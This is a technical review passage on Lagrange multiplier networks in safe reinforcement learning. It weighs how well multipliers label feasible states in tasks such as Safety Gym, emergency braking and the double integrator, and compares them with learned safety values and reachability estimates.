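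Seo criticises Feasible Actor-Critic for relying on inaccurate estimates and instead updates the multiplier with the cost observed at each step. This avoids the estimation error but changes what the multiplier means. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 8 m from an obstacle, is certain to crash but hasn't incurred a cost yet, so updates at that state never raise its multiplier. The multiplier there can rise only through overlap with states in which a collision is already happening. Overlap could explain why the multiplier rises in Seo's test runs as the robot approaches an obstacle.

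### Output layers and starting values

The last layer of a network multiplies features by weights and adds a bias, a constant that is the same for every state. If no further function follows this layer, raising the bias by 1 raises every output by 1, so the bias contributes 1 to the overlap between any two states, however different they are. In effect, the bias is a single shared multiplier that follows the average violation. Zhang and colleagues use ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, so under the same condition the features can only add to the last layer's overlap. Earlier layers can contribute overlaps of either sign.

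Ma and colleagues list a linear output layer for their networks and don't list a separate one for the multiplier. A linear output can become negative, and a negative multiplier would reward the policy for incurring cost. Unless the multiplier is kept from falling below zero, training keeps lowering it at safe states, which also lowers it at neighbouring states.

Seo, Yu and colleagues, and the software toolkit SafeRL-Kit all use a softplus output. Softplus keeps multipliers positive and also weakens the effect of safe states on their neighbours' multipliers. Its slope at an output of λ is 1 − e^(−λ), which is close to 1 for large multipliers and close to 0 for small ones. A safe state with a multiplier of 0.01 therefore has only about 1% of the effect it would otherwise have on a neighbour with a large multiplier. But its own multiplier also responds about 10,000 times more slowly to violations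 at that state, because the slope enters K(s, s) twice. If the multiplier of an infeasible state falls this low by mistake, it depends on updates at neighbouring states to rise again.

The multiplier's starting value acts as a default label for states that training hardly affects. Seo set the initial bias of the last layer to 0, 20, 40 or 60. If the rest of the network contributes little at first, softplus turns a bias of 0 into a multiplier of about 0.7 and a bias of 20 into a multiplier of 20. With a threshold of 2, an unvisited state would then start out classified as feasible with a bias of 0 and infeasible with a bias of 20.

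Training was also sensitive to the bias. With a bias of 0, the return rose for about 300 epochs, much as it would without a constraint, and then declined as the multipliers grew. A bias of 20 gave the best results, while 40 and 60 made the policy too cautious. But on another task, a bias of 20 made learning unstable, so Seo went back to 0.

### Learning rates

Seo's multipliers rose steadily from about 200 to about 500 at a learning rate of 0.003, and the return declined as they grew. At 0.03, they grew much faster and fluctuated strongly. The return ended near zero in both cases, so Seo chose 0.0003 for the later experiments.

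The steady climb at 0.003 may be due to the cost limit, which Seo appears to have set to zero on tasks of this kind. With a limit of zero, no observed cost can produce a negative update, and overlap spreads each increase to states where no cost occurred. The robot also incurs a cost at every step inside a hazard area, so even a good policy would keep raising the multipliers in these areas as long as it sometimes entered them.

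For convergence, the multiplier should learn more slowly than the policy. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues describe a slow multiplier network as capturing "the overall trends of feasibility", but they overstate what it retains when they add that λ(s) will reflect it if some policy during training made s safe. One safe policy lowers λ(s) by a single update, and later violations at s or its neighbours can cancel this. Remembering such a policy would require recording its cost value.

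The settings of Ma and colleagues don't maintain the required order. In both sets of tasks, they update the policy three times as often as the multiplier network. When learning rates are also counted, the multiplier network starts at about 56% of the policy's speed. But the policy's learning rate falls by a factor of 30 during training and the multiplier network's by a factor of only 10, so the multiplier network ends up about 1.7 times as fast as the policy.

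The falling rate also gives old data more influence. About 70% of the multiplier's total step size occurs in the first half of training, when the policy is worse and its violations are weaker evidence about feasibility.

The optimiser also affects how fast λ(s) grows. Ma and colleagues use Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. If every violation in the data shrank to a tenth of its size, the weights would soon move about as fast as before, so the growth of λ(s) per unit of learning rate is no longer an estimate of the violation.

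### Over-penalised and forgotten states

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why multiplier networks oscillate more than single multipliers. The first is that generalisation can penalise safe areas close to hazards, as happens to the car at 10.1 m. The second is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from data it no longer trains on. As the policy improves, it visits fewer dangerous states, so updates from the remaining data can erase penalties that are still needed.

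The overlap formula explains the forgetting. Suppose the multiplier has reached 10 for the feasible car at 10.1 m and 20 for the infeasible car at 9.8 m. The policy then learns to avoid the state at 9.8 m, so only the feasible car remains in the data, with a slack of 1. Each update lowers the feasible car's multiplier by the step size and the infeasible car's by 0.8 times the step size. By the time the feasible car's multiplier is close to zero, the infeasible car's has fallen to about 12, although that car is as certain to crash as before. With a linear output and no lower limit, its multiplier could fall further.

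A network takes longer to forget dangerous states when it trains on stored experience. Zhang and colleagues store up to two million steps of a four-million-step training run, and Ma and colleagues store 500,000. Seo's method learns only from the 30,000 new steps it collects each epoch, so a dangerous state can disappear from the data within one epoch.

### Training the network towards a target

One of ALaM's two changes to reduce the oscillations is a quadratic penalty, which changes the weight on cost in the policy's objective from λ(s) to λ(s) + ρ(V_c(s) − d), or to zero if that sum is negative. With ρ = 5, the highest value that Zhang and colleagues allow, the weight rises by 10 as soon as V_c(s) exceeds d by 2. The policy therefore reacts to danger before the multiplier has time to grow.

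The other change concerns how the multiplier network learns. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient ascent on the weights isn't true dual ascent, because the network distorts the step that each multiplier should take. They first calculate where dual ascent would move the multiplier:

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ(V_c(s) − d)).

They then train the network to reduce the squared difference between λ(s) and the target.

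Whether this corrects the spillover depends on whether the target stays fixed between gradient steps. In the two-car example, suppose both multipliers start at 10, ρ = 1, and the policy is fixed. The targets are 9 for the car at 10.1 m and 12 for the car at 9.8 m. Each gradient step changes a multiplier by 0.1 times the overlap-weighted sum of the remaining differences between the targets and the multipliers. The table compares a fixed target with one that the learner recalculates from the current network at every step.

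| Gradient steps | Feasible car, fixed target | Infeasible car, fixed target | Feasible car, recalculated target | Infeasible car, recalculated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.17 | 10.46 | 10.30 | 10.60 |
| 20 | 9.99 | 10.99 | 11.20 | 12.40 |
| 100 | 9.20 | 11.80 | 16.00 | 22.00 |

With a fixed target, the feasible car's multiplier first moves in the wrong direction and then reverses, because the network learns what the two cars have in common nine times faster than it learns the difference between them. With a recalculated target, the difference never shrinks, and the method is the same as gradient ascent with a rescaled step, apart from the lower limit of zero.

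Zhang and colleagues update the multiplier every 200 policy steps, taking five gradient steps each time. In their printed loss, they calculate the target from the current network, and they don't specify in their pseudocode whether the target stays fixed during the five steps. Even if it does, five small steps may leave most of the spillover uncorrected, as the first row of the table shows.

In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method, the paper replaces the regression with gradient ascent and trains both versions with five random seeds. The gradient-ascent version oscillated more and did worse on both return and cost. This is good evidence that the regression update trains better policies, but weaker evidence for the paper's explanation, because the lower limit of zero and the effective step size could also account for part of the difference. The ablation also doesn't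 test whether regression places the boundary more accurately. The paper's only evidence of that comes from heatmaps of the multiplier in two tasks.

### What ALaM's convergence theorem covers

The convergence proof of Zhang and colleagues relies on an optimal multiplier function, which doesn't exist if any starting state is infeasible. If one exists, no update moves the multipliers farther from it, the steps shrink to zero, and the multipliers converge to an optimal function.

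In an infeasible starting state, the exact update instead raises the multiplier by at least ρδ(s) every time, where δ(s) is the least violation. With ρ = 5 and δ(s) = 0.1, the target rises by at least 0.5 per update, so the network has to represent an ever steeper boundary.

The paper assumes that the multipliers remain square-integrable, which means that their squares have a finite average over the state space. Its justification is that a network has bounded outputs on a bounded state space. This holds for each network in the sequence, but the bound can grow from one update to the next.

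The theorem also assumes that the network fits every target exactly, which excludes spillover and the transition band. It proves only weak convergence, which means that averages over regions of states converge but the values at individual states may not. For example, multipliers that alternate between 0 and 2 in ever thinner stripes converge weakly to 1, although no state has a multiplier of 1. So even when every starting state is feasible, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the multiplier of any particular state converges.

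## How well do multiplier labels match the true feasible region?

No published study appears to have compared multiplier labels with a computed feasible region. The direct evidence is eleven frames from robot simulations and one set of heatmaps, which researchers judged by whether the values looked plausible. Ganai and colleagues argue from learning rates alone that a multiplier network captures feasibility. They also note that λ(s) rises again if the policy stops satisfying the constraint at s. That state is feasible, since an earlier policy satisfied the constraint there, so even on their account the multiplier depends partly on the current policy.

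### Six frames from two episodes

Ma and colleagues selected three frames from one episode of each of two Safety Gym tasks. In Point-Button the robot presses buttons among static and moving obstacles, and in Car-Goal it drives to a target. Each frame shows the multiplier and the estimated cost value, and the threshold for an infeasible state is 2.

| Task | Frame | Behaviour | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
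| Point-Button | 1 | turns and waits for moving blocks | infeasible |
| Point-Button | 2 | steers around blocks | boundary |
| Point-Button | 3 | drives straight | inside |
| Car-Goal | 1 | steers around blocks | boundary |
| Car-Goal | 2 | drives straight | inside |
| Car-Goal | 3 | drives straight | inside |

The order makes sense because the multiplier falls as the robot gets clear of obstacles. But the paper has no independent label for any of the frames. Even if someone confirmed all six labels, and the frames were a random sample, the error rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. Only one frame is labeled infeasible, so the error rate for that label could be as high as 95% at the same confidence level.

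That single label is doubtful. A state in this task is infeasible only if every policy has a cost value above 10 from it. Each dangerous step adds a cost of 1 and γ is 0.99, so ten consecutive dangerous steps, starting immediately, add up to only 9.6. Ma and colleagues describe standing still as the safest policy in this frame. If the blocks would have hit the robot for no more than a few steps while it stood there, the state was feasible and the label was wrong. They don't report how much cost the robot incurred while standing still.

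The change of label between the first two frames allows a further check. As before, C(s) is the lowest cost value that any policy can reach from s. If the environment is deterministic and the robot gets from s to another state s′ in n steps, then

C(s) ≤ (discounted cost of those n steps) + 0.99ⁿ · C(s′),

because a policy could follow the same path and then act as safely as possible. Suppose s is infeasible and s′ is feasible, so that C(s) > 10 and C(s′) ≤ 10. The discounted cost along the way must then exceed 10 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ). For a wait of 100 steps this is 6.3, which takes at least seven dangerous steps. If the robot waited without incurring any cost, at least one of the two labels was wrong. (In a random environment, a robot can also leave an infeasible state by luck.) Researchers could apply this check to any recorded episode without computing the feasible region.

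A conflict between reward and safety explains all three Point-Button frames equally well. The button lies beyond the moving blocks, so the policy waits only under a heavy penalty. Once the blocks have moved away, the conflict eases and a smaller multiplier is enough. A feasible state's multiplier can therefore exceed the threshold of 2 if the conflict is strong enough.

Ma and colleagues also use the frames to argue that the cost value alone isn't enough. They report that the estimated cost was above the limit in both the waiting frame and the first Car-Goal frame, but that only the waiting frame had a multiplier above 2. They conclude that a designer must keep the robot out of the waiting state, whereas a better policy could make the Car-Goal state feasible. They tested neither claim. They could have trained further to see whether the cost in the Car-Goal state fell below 10, or restored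 the simulator to the waiting state and searched for a policy that met the limit.

The same paper plots the cost values of a batch of Point-Button states during training. After training, most of them are within the limit, and Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to infeasible states in the batch. An insufficiently trained policy would also leave some states above the limit. The paper doesn't report whether the states still above the limit were the ones with large multipliers, which would have been a useful, if indirect, test of the labels.

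Their emergency-braking figure shows the true feasible region but no multipliers, because the policy tested there has an averaged constraint. They could have trained Feasible Actor-Critic on the same task and compared its multipliers with the formula at the same grid points, but they would have needed different training data. They drew every starting state from the feasible region, so a multiplier network would have trained on infeasible states only when a poor policy drove the car into one.

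### Heatmaps over position and speed

Zhang and colleagues examine the multipliers more systematically, plotting them over the whole arena at several robot velocities. They do this for ALaM and for SAC-LagNet, their version of the older network trained by gradient ascent. In the Goal task, ALaM's multipliers separate the obstacles from the free space around them. The multipliers around the obstacles rise with speed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to longer braking distances. SAC-LagNet's multipliers separate the two areas poorly and are almost uniformly high at high speed.

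A nearly uniform map can't label states, because any threshold puts almost the whole arena on the same side. The heatmaps are therefore good evidence that ALaM's network is the more informative of the two, but weaker evidence about the original Feasible Actor-Critic. Zhang and colleagues trained SAC-LagNet with a cost limit of 0.1, whereas Ma and colleagues used 10 in their Safety Gym tasks. At a limit of 0.1, multipliers fall very slowly after early violations, which could explain some of the high values.

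Inside an obstacle, the true label is known without computation. The robot immediately incurs a cost of 1, so its cost value is at least 1 under every policy, and the state is infeasible at every speed. A yes-or-no indicator should therefore have the same value for all these states, but ALaM's multipliers there fall as speed rises. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a faster robot leaving the obstacle sooner.

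This explanation fits a multiplier that grows in proportion to the least violation δ(s). The table gives δ(s) for a robot that needs a given number of steps to leave an obstacle and then incurs no more cost.

| Steps needed to leave | Lowest cost value | Least violation δ(s) for d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 4.90 | 4.80 |
| 20 | 18.21 | 18.11 |

With exact multipliers and the same number of updates, the slow robot's multiplier would end up nearly four times as large as that of a robot that leaves the obstacle in five steps. A threshold between the two values would wrongly label the faster robot feasible while it is inside the obstacle. The multiplier would still work correctly as a graded measure of unavoidable harm, because a shorter crossing does less harm.

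The heatmaps don't establish that growth in proportion to δ(s) is the cause. Zhang and colleagues say that the robot rarely reached extreme speeds in training, so the multipliers of fast states may be lower because they received fewer updates. Their maps vary the speed but not the length of training. Maps from several stages would help separate the two explanations. If least violation sets the growth rate, doubling the length of training should roughly double the multipliers inside obstacles and preserve their ratios, while the multipliers of feasible states level off.

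The multipliers in their second set of maps seem to reflect something besides feasibility. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward by driving counter-clockwise around a circle without crossing a boundary. When the robot is stationary, ALaM's multipliers are spatially symmetric. When it is moving east, the high values shift to the right and concentrate in the lower right. Zhang and colleagues explain that eastward momentum combined with counter-clockwise steering makes a collision more likely there.

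The feasible region doesn't depend on the policy, so counter-clockwise steering can't change it. Reflecting the arena from top to bottom leaves an eastward velocity unchanged. If the boundary and the robot's dynamics are also symmetric, a state in the lower right and its mirror image in the upper right have the same least violation, so either both are feasible or neither is. Their multipliers can still differ for reasons that shouldn't affect a feasibility label: the reward may favour one direction of travel, the policy may perform better on one side, or the training data may cover the two sides unequally.

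Zhang and colleagues call their multipliers "well-calibrated". A risk score is usually called calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of states with a score of 0.2 should lead to an accident. The paper reports no such comparison, and multipliers have no natural scale for making one. Its evidence is that the maps look physically reasonable, which is a weak test because many wrong boundaries would also look reasonable. The hand-designed safety index in the FAC-SIS experiments also responds plausibly to distance and speed, yet many simulated trajectories with that index reached an infeasible state.

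### Warnings in states that the robot escapes

Seo evaluated a multiplier network using five frames from two test scenarios of the Point Goal task. The network's output was low when no obstacle was nearby or the robot wasn't heading for one, and rose as the robot approached an obstacle. Seo concludes that the network can assess at test time whether a state is potentially unsafe.

The five frames test a different notion of feasibility from the other papers because Seo updates the multiplier with the cost at the current step. In this task, the robot incurs a cost when it is inside a hazard, a circle with a radius of 0.2. If the limit is zero, the infeasible states are the positions inside the circle, so position alone would give a perfect label. The advance warning that Seo observed must then come from something other than this constraint, such as overlap between nearby states.

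Seo also reports that when the output was high, the robot changed its behaviour and avoided the hazard. If it never entered the hazard, the state was feasible even under a hard safety condition, and the high value marked danger that the robot could still avoid. The waiting robot in Point-Button may be another example.

Seo suggests that a safety filter could use this kind of warning to override dangerous actions. The filter would need the warning while the robot can still stop or turn away, so a test should measure how long before the last moment when it can do so the output crosses a threshold. Five frames can't provide this measurement. A suitable experiment would drive the robot towards hazards at different speeds, find the last moment when full braking or turning still works, and record how often the warning comes too late.

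### A missed comparison

Ma, Liu and colleagues nearly had the data for a direct test. Their FAC-SIS algorithm trains a multiplier network on a one-step condition on the safety index. In an appendix, they divide the states and actions of a small navigation task into a fine grid, try every action in every state, and mark a state as infeasible if no action works. The resulting labels are true up to the spacing of the grid, and they cover the kind of constraint that the multipliers are meant to enforce.

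The paper compares the infeasible states with the states the robot encountered under three distributions of starting positions, and finds very little overlap. Both this and the paper's other ground-truth comparison concern the safety index. Neither the paper nor its appendices contain a plot of the multiplier.

The experiment would be easy to repeat with a multiplier map, but the learned index would be a poor choice for it. Only 1% of simulated trajectories reached an infeasible state with that index, so the network would have few such states to learn from, and a map that labeled every state feasible would score well. The hand-designed index would provide a more balanced test, because 30% of simulated trajectories reached an infeasible state with it.

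### A test that would settle the question

The double integrator, a point mass moving along a line, is simple enough that its feasible region can be determined exactly. Its state is a position x and a velocity v, both of which must stay between −5 and 5, and the controller chooses an acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5. Yu and colleagues computed the feasible region numerically and used it to check their learned safety value. Their algorithm also trains a capped multiplier network, but they don't compare its output with the region.

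A mass moving right at speed v needs a distance of v² to stop, so its state is feasible if x + v² ≤ 5. For a mass moving left, the condition is −x + v² ≤ 5. The feasible region covers 42% of the square of allowed positions and velocities.

The true labels must be based on the same constraint as the multipliers. Suppose each step outside the square has a cost of 1, a step lasts 0.1 seconds, γ is 0.99, and the mass can return to the square after leaving it. Even under full braking, a mass in an infeasible state leaves the square within about 63 steps, so its lowest possible cost value is at least 0.99^63, or 0.53. If the limit on the cost value is 0.1, the formula and the limit give the same region, apart from small errors caused by the time step. If the limit is 10, the mass could spend ten steps outside and still meet the constraint, so the researcher would have to compute a larger region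 by dynamic programming on a grid.

The reward should favour moving the mass towards an edge. If it favoured the centre, safety and reward would rarely conflict, and most feasible states would have multipliers close to zero. The labels would then look more accurate than in tasks where the reward encourages risk.

Training three versions of the multiplier would show where any errors come from.

| Multiplier | Violation used in the update | Sources of error |
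|---|---|---|
| one stored number per grid cell | calculated from the known dynamics | threshold, length of training, quality of the policy |
| network | calculated from the known dynamics | the same, plus spillover between states |
| network | estimated by a cost network | the same, plus errors in the cost estimates |

For each version, the researcher would vary the threshold from zero to the largest multiplier and, at each value, count misses (infeasible states labelled feasible) separately from false alarms (feasible states labelled infeasible). Overall accuracy would not distinguish these errors. For example, labelling every state in the square infeasible would be 58% accurate and produce no misses, but every feasible state would be a false alarm.

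Errors near the boundary also need a separate count, because that is where a robot most needs the label. States whose position is within 0.25 of the boundary make up only about 3% of the square, so a method that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still be about 97% accurate.

A sweep also finds the best threshold in hindsight, which a user can't do without knowing the true region. The researcher should therefore choose the threshold on some training runs and measure the errors on others. The gradient-ratio rule of Ma and colleagues needs no true labels, so the researcher could run the same test on it without changing the rule.

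The whole procedure needs repeating with different random seeds, because 10,000 grid points from one network aren't 10,000 independent tests. It also needs repeating at several training lengths, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the usual number of updates, because the multipliers may still be rising when training ends, as they were in one of Seo's runs. If large multipliers identify infeasible states, longer training should reduce misses at a fixed threshold without increasing false alarms.

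The most revealing addition would be a test that restricts the policy to less acceleration than the environment allows. Suppose the environment allows accelerations up to 0.5 but the policy network can output only 0.4. The policy then needs a distance of 1.25v² to stop, so it cannot stay safe from about a tenth of the feasible region. The theory predicts that the multipliers of these states will grow as if the states were infeasible. The size of this effect would show how far the labels follow the policy instead of the environment. The researcher could then look for the same pattern in ordinary training by comparing the labels with both the true feasible region and the region from which the trained policy stays safe.

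The test should also include a simpler label that marks a state as infeasible whenever the current policy's estimated cost value is above the limit. Ma and colleagues introduced the multiplier as an indicator because they considered this label inadequate. If the multiplier misses at least as many infeasible states as this label at the same false-alarm rate, it adds nothing beyond what the learner's existing cost network provides.

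Researchers already run this kind of comparison for learned safety values. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025), for example, plots a trained network's safe set against the exact solution for a double integrator. The plot also marks a hazard zone, part of which the network classified as safe before verification.

Yang and colleagues point out that the computation needed for an exact grid solution grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the double integrator, which has two state variables, needs 10,000 grid points, and the simulated quadrotor of Yu and colleagues, with six, would need a trillion. Their Safety Gym robots have at least 76 sensor readings.

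In such tasks, a researcher can still look for false alarms by resetting the simulator to a state with a large multiplier and training a policy from there only to minimise cost. If that policy meets the cost limit, the state is feasible and the label is wrong. If it doesn't, the state may be infeasible or training may have missed a policy that meets the limit, so the test can't confirm that the label is right.

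## Is the multiplier a better indicator than a learned safety value?

Ma and colleagues prefer the multiplier to the cost value as an indicator, partly because learned cost values are too inaccurate to locate the boundary of the feasible region. This inaccuracy is not a reason to prefer the multiplier, because the multiplier's updates use the same learned cost value and accumulate its errors.

Their stronger argument is that a cost value above the limit doesn't show whether a better policy would bring the cost within it. Suppose two states have a cost value of 14, with a limit of 10, but their multipliers are 0.1 and 500. In the first state, the objective has barely penalized cost, so a safer policy may well exist. In the second, cost has dominated the objective for a long time without coming down to the limit. The multiplier therefore carries information that a single cost value lacks.

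A learner can get this information more directly by training a separate network to predict C(s), the lowest cost value that any policy can reach. The network is trained using the dynamic-programming equation for C(s), which Yang and colleagues call the risky Bellman equation. The learner can then compare C(s) with d without setting an extra threshold or waiting for a multiplier to grow.

When the limit is zero, however, C(s) is hard for a network to represent. In the braking task at 20 m/s, a car 40 m from the obstacle can just stop, so C(s) is zero. A car one centimetre closer crashes after about 40 steps, so C(s) jumps to about 0.67, which a network has to smooth out. The safety value under full braking, v²/10 − D, changes continuously, crossing zero at the boundary. Yang and colleagues think safety values can represent feasible regions more accurately when the constraint is a continuous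 quantity such as distance.

### The safety Bellman equation

The best achievable safety value, V_h*(s), is the smallest worst-case constraint value that any policy can reach from s. In a deterministic environment it satisfies the safety Bellman equation, which Yu and colleagues credit to a 2019 paper by Jaime Fisac and colleagues:

V_h*(s) = max( h(s), min over actions of V_h*(s′) ),

where s′ is the next state. The worst moment of a trajectory is either now or later, and the policy can influence only what happens later. A state is feasible exactly when V_h*(s) ≤ 0.

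For example, take a car travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle, with h = −D and steps of 0.1 seconds. After one step of full braking, the car is travelling at 19.5 m/s, 43.025 m from the obstacle, and the value is 38.025 − 43.025 = −5. After one step without braking, it is still travelling at 20 m/s, 43 m from the obstacle, and the value is −3. The smaller value is −5, so V_h* = max(−45, −5) = −5.

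This calculation doesn't use the current policy. Even if the policy never brakes, the learner can find the value −5 by combining single braking steps from different episodes. This also helps with the car that has an empty lane beside it but has only learned to brake. If the training data contain enough hard steering from states along the escape route, the safety value can show that the route exists before the policy uses it. It gives the same false alarm as the multiplier if the data contain no such steering.

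The equation has a flaw, which is that it has more than one solution. A function that equals the largest possible h in every state also satisfies it, and labels every state infeasible. Algorithms therefore use a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max( h(s), min over actions of V(s′) ).

This version has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it. But the solution is never larger than the true safety value, so some infeasible states appear feasible. In the braking task with γ = 0.99, the apparent boundary at 20 m/s is 35.0 m from the obstacle instead of 40 m. A car at 38 m counts as feasible, although it will hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. With γ = 0.999, the apparent boundary is at 39.5 m. The error is smaller when the violation is closer in time. At 10 m/s and γ = 0.99, the boundary moves only from 10 m to 9.3 m.

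### A safety value for the region, a multiplier for the policy

Yu and colleagues use both quantities in Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL). The capped multiplier only sets the weight of the constraint in the policy's objective. They find the feasible region by checking where the learned safety value is at or below zero. This change of indicator came partly from Haitong Ma, a joint first author of the RCRL paper, who had proposed the multiplier in *Feasible Actor-Critic* as its first author.

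RCRL doesn't learn V_h*. It learns the safety value of its current policy, which satisfies the same equation with the policy's own action in place of the minimum. Ma's objection to the cost value therefore also applies, because a positive value may mean only that the policy needs improvement. Yu and colleagues respond with a proposition that the policy's own feasible region equals the true one if the starting states cover the whole feasible region and the policy satisfies the constraint from every feasible state. This is correct, but it assumes that training has succeeded. Before then, an exact safety value for the current policy can produce false alarms but no misses, since a policy that stays safe from s proves that s is feasible.

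Yu and colleagues report that, on the double integrator, the learned region matches the one they computed numerically, while a controller based on a hand-designed barrier function has a smaller region. They show this in a plot but give no error rate or other measure of agreement. Even so, this is better evidence than any published for multiplier labels.

The task may have been easy. The paper gives the reward as the squared norm of the state plus the squared acceleration. If the reward was meant to be negative, as is usual in such tasks, it already encourages the policy to move the mass towards the centre, where safety and reward rarely conflict.

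In a second task, a simulated quadrotor follows a circle but must keep its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5 m. Yu and colleagues plot the learned region at vertical speeds of −1, 0 and 1. At the edge of the allowed band, states in which the quadrotor is moving outwards correctly have positive values. The final policy had no violations in tests, but these began from four positions where hovering was safe, so they were not a test of the learned boundary.

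The region could have been computed here too. In a standard model of a planar quadrotor, horizontal position and speed don't affect altitude, which leaves four relevant state variables out of six. The 2024 survey by Ganai and colleagues reports that researchers have used grid methods on systems with up to six dimensions.

### Violation probabilities for random environments

The sign of a safety value is harder to interpret when outcomes are random. Suppose the earlier car, traveling at 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle with a 2% chance of ice, would stop 5 m short on a dry road but overshoot by 10 m on ice. The expected worst value is 0.98 · (−5) + 0.02 · 10 = −4.7, which is negative even though one car in fifty crashes. Using the worst outcome instead gives +10, which doesn't show that a crash is unlikely.

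In their 2023 work on RESPO, Ganai and colleagues replace the safety value with a reachability estimation function φ(s), the probability that the policy will ever violate the constraint from s. They learn it from the equation

φ(s) = max( 1 if s violates the constraint now and 0 otherwise, expected value of φ(s′) ).

For the car in the example, φ is 0.02. A state belongs to the policy's feasible region if φ(s) = 0. A network rarely outputs exactly zero, and in many random environments no state has a true probability of zero, so the user has to choose an acceptable probability. Unlike a multiplier threshold, this probability has a meaning outside the training run. The user can also test whether a state meets it by running the policy many times from that state and counting violations.

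To judge whether a state is feasible under any policy, Ganai and colleagues use φ for the policy with the lowest expected discounted cost. If some policy is certain to stay safe from a state, this one is too, so φ is correctly zero there. In other states, φ may be higher than the lowest achievable probability of a violation. For example, suppose one route has a 10% chance of a violation with a cost of 10, and another has a 50% chance of a violation with a cost of 1. The second route has the lower expected cost (0.5 against 1), so φ is 50%, although taking the first would reduce the probability to 10%.

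Ganai and colleagues also criticise RCRL for minimising only the worst violation outside the feasible region, which doesn't ensure that the system returns to safety when it can. For example, a quadrotor at 1.8 m, 0.3 m above its limit, has a safety value of 0.3 whether it returns to the allowed band over ten steps or stays at 1.8 m forever. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is about 1.6 if it returns and 30 if it stays. RESPO minimises the discounted cost in infeasible states. Ganai and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment this leads back to the feasible region whenever some policy can get there, provided γ is close enough to 1.

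They add that safety values give a weak training signal, because an improvement that leaves the worst moment unchanged doesn't change the value of any earlier state. This can slow learning, but it doesn't make a correctly learned label wrong. For example, the quadrotor at 1.8 m is infeasible whether or not it returns. RCRL's equation applies only to deterministic environments and policies, which is the most important objection for detection.

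### Errors in learned safety values

Learned safety values can also misplace the boundary. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* studies safety filters, which block an action if a network Q(s, a) gives it a positive safety value. After initial training, the network classified some hazardous states as safe in all four tasks.

These errors must come from the network's approximation rather than from discounting, because even the discounted value is positive in a state that already violates the constraint. A user who can measure h(s) could correct them by taking the larger of h(s) and the network's output. But the same kind of error can occur in a state where the violation is still in the future, and measuring h(s) there doesn't reveal it.

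The paper therefore proves the filter's labels correct after training. It checks two conditions for every state and action:

- If Q(s, a) ≤ 0, then s satisfies the constraint now.
- If Q(s, a) ≤ 0, then some action a′ in the next state s′ has Q(s′, a′) ≤ 0.

Together they guarantee that a system that starts with an accepted action can stay safe forever. A solver searches for counterexamples, and further training on them corrects the network until none remain. The search requires a model of the environment, but the finished filter doesn't.

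The corrections make the accepted set smaller, as the paper's figures for its size show.

| Task | After fine-tuning | After verification | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.785 | 0.529 | 33% |
| 2D double integrator | 0.648 | 0.472 | 27% |
| Unicycle | 0.768 | 0.690 | 10% |
| Robot arm | 0.664 | 0.496 | 25% |

These sizes don't measure accuracy, because the paper compares a learned set with the true one only for the double integrator. There, the verified set is smaller than the true feasible region, so the filter rejects some feasible states. An ordinary fully connected network ended with an empty set in every task, which meets both conditions automatically but labels every state infeasible. The successful network multiplies state features by action features.

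This kind of verification proves that accepted states are feasible, but not that rejected states are infeasible. Proving infeasibility would take a lower bound on the safety value, similar to the lower bound on costs that proves infeasibility under a cost limit. A function W is such a bound if, at every state, it is no larger than the right-hand side of the discounted equation with W in place of V. If W(s) > 0, then s is infeasible.

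### Which indicator do researchers use now?

Recent work mostly uses safety values. The tutorial by Yang and colleagues, whose journal version is *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2026), describes five functions that can represent a feasible region, and the multiplier isn't one of them. Two of the five, control barrier functions and safety indices, define a set that the system can always remain in. The other three are the cost value, the safety value, and a constraint decay function γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. Each of these three summarises a whole trajectory in one number.

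The tutorial's own training method doesn't use a multiplier for optimisation either. It maximises reward in states that currently count as feasible and minimises the feasibility function in the others. In the braking task, the policy's feasible region grew and was close to the true one after 10,000 iterations. But Yang and colleagues gave the learner the exact formula for the safety value in this task, so the result doesn't test whether a network can learn it. They warn that learned functions of this kind may not provide strong safety guarantees, because data and network capacity are limited and training is imperfect.

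*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) also uses a learned safety value to switch between two objectives. It trains a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise and can represent several separate safe routes. Where the learned value is at or below zero, the objective is to increase reward using actions that the safety network classifies as safe. Where the value is above zero, the objective is to reduce the worst violation.

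Li and colleagues show how to turn a bound on the network's error into a safety margin. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, a state with an estimate of −ε or lower must be feasible. For a constraint in metres, a maximum error of half a metre calls for a threshold of −0.5 m, whatever the reward. Multipliers have no such simple rule, because their finite values depend on both the reward and the constraint. Li and colleagues don't prove that their network meets any error bound, and they keep the threshold at zero in their experiments.

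Their estimate also still depends on the current policy, because they approximate the minimum over all actions using one action sampled from the policy and random variations of it. These candidates may not include a very different action that would avoid a violation from that state. In one quadrotor task, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations but made tracking less accurate.

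The same study roughly compares types of indicator. Each method labels a set of starting states using its own learned safety estimate, and a test run of its policy then shows whether each state was actually safe for that policy. On all three control tasks, the method with an averaged cost constraint wrongly accepted more unsafe states than any other method. This supports safety values, but each method had a different policy, so the correct labels also differed. The test also measures each policy's own feasible region rather than the true one, and it includes no labels based on multiplier size.

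Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that learning the safety value V_h* takes many unsafe samples, which are scarce where failures are dangerous. Their method simulates violations with a learned model of the environment and a cost function. A language model writes the cost function from a description of the constraint, and the function also marks states close to danger as unsafe so that violations occur within fewer simulated steps.

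Multipliers still have some use as indicators, as the 2026 heatmaps of Zhang and colleagues show.

### Comparing the indicators

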